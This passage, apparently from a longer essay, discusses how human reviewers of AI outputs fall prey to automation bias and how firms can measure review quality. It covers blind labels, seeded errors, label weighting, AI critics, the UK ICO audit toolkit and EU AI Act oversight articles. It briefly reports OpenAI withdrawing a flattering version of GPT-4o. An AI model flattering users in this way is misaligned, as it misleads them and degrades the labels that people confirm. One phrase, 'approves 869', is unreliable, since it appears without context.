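Blind labels help most where review is worst, but a small share of them isn't enough for a firm whose reviewers accept everything. They also take more time than confirmations. In *ImageInWords*, Garg, Burns and colleagues (2024) had people write long image descriptions by improving a machine's draft and then each other's versions. They report that this produced descriptions about 20% longer in 30% less time than when people worked in parallel.

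Ideally, the blind labellers should not spend the rest of the day confirming the model's outputs. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people took on a network's bias even though they always answered before seeing its answer.

### Two reviewers and one suggestion

When two reviewers have seen the same suggestion, they may agree often because they miss the same errors. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and two reviewers each catch half of its errors and raise no false alarms.

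| The two reviewers | Agree with each other | Both accept | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss errors independently | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Miss exactly the same errors | 100% | 90% | 89% |

The two reviewers in the bottom row agree perfectly, but the second adds nothing, because 89% of accepted outputs are right whether one reviewer accepts them or both do. Two people who read the table without seeing a suggestion give much better evidence. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong numbers, an answer they agree on is right more than 99% of the time.

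The image descriptions raise this problem. Garg and colleagues treated the similarity between successive versions of a description, measured by shared word sequences, as a proxy for quality. They used fewer reviewers once similarity reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they retrained the drafting model on the results after every 1,000 images. Similarity would rise if the drafts improved, but also if reviewers changed less of each draft, and reviewers were instructed to remove only obvious errors. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a machine had written the earlier text, which may have reduced undue trust in the machine.

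Direct comparisons with other people's work provide better evidence for these descriptions. On one set of images, human judges found fewer invented details in the new descriptions 47% of the time and fewer in an earlier human-written set 5% of the time. They saw no difference in the rest.

### Weighting labels and holding them back

A developer who trusts confirmed labels less can still train on them but give each one less weight. Suppose a firm has 2,000 independent labels, all correct, and 8,000 confirmed ones, of which 10% are wrong. With equal weights, 8% of the training signal is wrong. If each confirmed label counts for a quarter, the 8,000 together count as much as 2,000 independent labels, and the wrong share falls to 5%. However, the model also learns less from the 7,200 confirmed labels that are right, and this loss can outweigh the benefit. In the image classifier that researchers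 followed through 90 rounds, extra data improved accuracy more than its wrong labels reduced it. The firm can try several weights and keep the one that gives the best results on its independent test set.

Corrections can be less reliable than acceptances, even though a reviewer who types a new number has at least looked for one. When most outputs are right, a few false alarms can make up a large share of the corrections. If 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, the catch rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, reviewers accept 86 outputs, of which 10 (12%) are wrong. They change the other 14, four of which were already right. If every needless change introduces an error, 29% of the corrections are wrong.

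A firm can also hold back a whole batch of confirmed labels when reviewers catch too few of the seeded errors in it. For example, if reviewers normally catch 60%, the firm might hold back any batch in which they catch fewer than half. Each batch needs enough seeded errors for the firm to tell a real decline from bad luck.

| Seeded errors per batch | Good batches held back (catch rate still 60%) | Bad batches held back (catch rate down to 40%) |
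|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 76% |
| 50 | 6% | 90% |

The firm must then either pay someone to recheck the batch or not use it. It should apply the rule to each type of error separately, because good results on mistyped digits can hide a sharp drop in results on errors of definition.

### Comparing and reversing updates

Before a new model replaces an old one, the firm can run both on the same independent test set. Using the same tables makes a small difference easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tables, the new model gets 60 right that the old one got wrong, and 40 wrong that the old one got right. The improvement is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 4 points. If the firm had tested each model on a different 1,000 tables, the interval would run from about −1.5 to 5.5 points.

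Reviewed labels are a poor substitute in this comparison. If reviewers made the labels by confirming the old model's outputs, every error they missed counts as correct for the old model, and a new model that reads the table correctly is marked wrong.

The best evidence for keeping an old model as a benchmark is the hospital simulation by Adam and colleagues, in which the old model outperformed the regularly updated one only when the feedback loop was present. A firm therefore can't assume that either model is better. It also has to compare them on each type of error, because overall accuracy can rise while one bias grows.

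A firm can reverse an update only if it keeps the previous model ready to use. OpenAI could begin to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. Restoring the old model doesn't remove the labels that people confirmed while the bad model was making the suggestions. If those labels stay in the training data, the next round of training brings back some of the fault, so the firm needs its label records to find and remove them. Some effects, such as a patient's treatment, can't be reversed.

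### AI critics and AI raters

A second AI system can look for errors in the first one's output, as OpenAI's code critics did, or rate the output in place of a person. It adds less when it misses the same errors as the reviewers. If reviewers miss 50% of errors and the critic misses 40%, together they miss 20% when their misses are independent. They miss 40% when the critic finds every error the reviewers find and a few more. This assumes that reviewers recognise a real error once the critic points it out. They may also accept its false alarms.

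An AI critic is most useful when it has information that the reviewers lack. In Recchia and colleagues' second study (2025), a list of points to research did not make the freelancers more accurate. The same model had written both the list and the answer. In Dong, Lin and Lee's 2026 study of teaching videos, however, the AI system detected a biology mistake that all 12 experts had accepted.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that models and people can also struggle with the same material. They tested models from four companies on the relabelled Duolingo texts and scored them with F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. All four did worst at recognising when the speaker was a child. The best score was 44%, compared with 93% for recognising a female speaker. Rarity can't explain this, because the data contained more child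 speakers than female ones. The child labels were also among those people changed most when they relabelled the texts. Because this compares kinds of label, it doesn't show that models and people fail on the same sentences, and some of the texts may have no clear answer. Still, it suggests that using a critic from another company may not help with the hardest labels.

The models also depended on rules that people had written, and most scores fell when the researchers removed the detailed rules from the instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 83% to 24% at recognising a speaker who eats meat. If a firm's experts misunderstand how to count emissions from purchased electricity and put that mistake in the rules for both the reviewers and the critic, both will approve the same wrong figures. A critic trained on confirmed labels can also learn to approve errors that reviewers missed.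 The firm can measure this by planting errors and comparing the catch rate and false alarms with and without the critic.

### The British toolkit

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, publishes an audit toolkit for organisations that use AI. Its *Human review* page describes two risks. The first is that automation bias, or a system that reviewers can't interpret, makes the review meaningless, so that people lose protections against fully automated decisions. The second is that "inappropriate actions by human reviewers" may lead to "the corruption of the AI system" and introduce errors "which would not have existed otherwise".

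That wording fits a reviewer who changes a right answer to a wrong one better than a reviewer who approves 869, since the model had already made that error. But if the next model learns to repeat it, those later errors might not have happened without the approval. The toolkit doesn't explicitly state this connection between automation bias and training data.

To meet the regulator's expectations on corruption, an organisation can log reviewers' decisions and reasons, test its process on a sample of decisions, and allow decisions to be reviewed again or overturned, for instance if there is "one rogue human reviewer". It can also keep the developer's review separate from that of the organisation using the system. For meaningful review, the toolkit calls for a log of when reviewers overrode the AI. A log of overrides alone would omit the outputs that reviewers accepted, including the errors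 they missed.

The toolkit also lists "mystery shopping", but only among its "options to consider", a weaker list than the ways to meet its expectations. In these exercises, "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". This probably means that the organisation supplies misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees, as with a seeded error. Taken literally, the wording describes misleading reviewers after they disagree, which would test whether they can be talked out of a sound objection. The toolkit also states that the exercise "ensures" meaningful input, but a test can only measure that, and the toolkit doesn't specify how many tests to run or what catch rate to aim for.

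British law on automated decisions recently moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the regulator, the ICO, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. In *Meaningful human involvement*, which discusses recruitment, the ICO says employers may choose between meaningful human involvement and fully automated decisions with safeguards. The definition of "meaningful" therefore determines which rules apply.

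The ICO's draft guidance on this question is not yet final, as far as the public record shows. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists "forthcoming" guidance on AI and automated decisions as a next step. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) describes regulations that also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on both subjects. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) explains that such a code carries more weight than guidance because the regulator takes it into account when enforcing the law. The ICO was still collecting evidence for the code in November.

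The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the draft guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, but only 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how many errors the checks find.

Neither the guidance nor the code is likely to cover much labelling work. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, concludes that an official's feedback to a model during training does not directly invoke Article 22, the provision on automated decisions, although general data protection principles apply if the work involves personal data. The report describes the law before the latest changes took effect, but the new rules also concern decisions about people. The emissions reviewers handle company figures and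 do not make such decisions.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in education, asylum and criminal justice. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current consolidated text, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law. The article doesn't require either person to judge before seeing the system's match, so the same suggestion may sway both.

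Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. A provider can design a better screen but has little control over caseloads, motivation or management. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose competent overseers, but doesn't give that organisation the duty concerning automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers have more definite guidance than "awareness".

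Article 15 covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale or into use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Developers must remove the risk that biased outputs shape the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. Label records, blind labels and the comparison of updates might all qualify, but the article does not list them. It also leaves unclear whether a system continues to learn if its developer collects confirmed outputs for six months and then trains a replacement, which is how many loops in this field work.

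Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in education or asylum.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are, or help to keep safe, products such as medical devices.

According to the regulation, compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and arrangements for national supervision were late. Systems already in use on those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, and the regulation does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

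### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Rules like these may do harm if people can't perform the oversight they require. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they rarely cited evidence that oversight works. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what the policies expect. In Green's view, requiring oversight anyway makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employees who operate it.

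Green gives the example of a black man in Detroit who was wrongfully arrested after facial recognition software produced a false match. The companies behind the software and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds that responsibility lies mainly with those who decided to use the software. He says that if officials don't trust an algorithm unless people often overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it.

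Green concedes that better design could improve oversight, and mentions asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. People catch some kinds of error well, as the emissions reviewers did with misspelt digits, so the case against oversight is weaker for simple checks than for judgements that exceed the reviewer's knowledge. Under the AI Act, which was only a proposal when Green wrote, oversight cannot replace a sound system. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to address risks that remain after providers have met the other requirements, and Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

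The last reply is only partly convincing. The specific remedy for automation bias is awareness, but Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, also warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

Green would require a government agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before starting. Green does not want algorithms to decide alone. It makes sense to demand the same kind of evidence from a firm that describes its training data as "human-verified". The firm could partly meet that demand by reporting how many realistic seeded errors its reviewers catch, together with their false-alarm rate. Article 15 will require providers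 of high-risk systems to declare how accurate the system is, but the law does not require them to report how many of its errors their reviewers catch.
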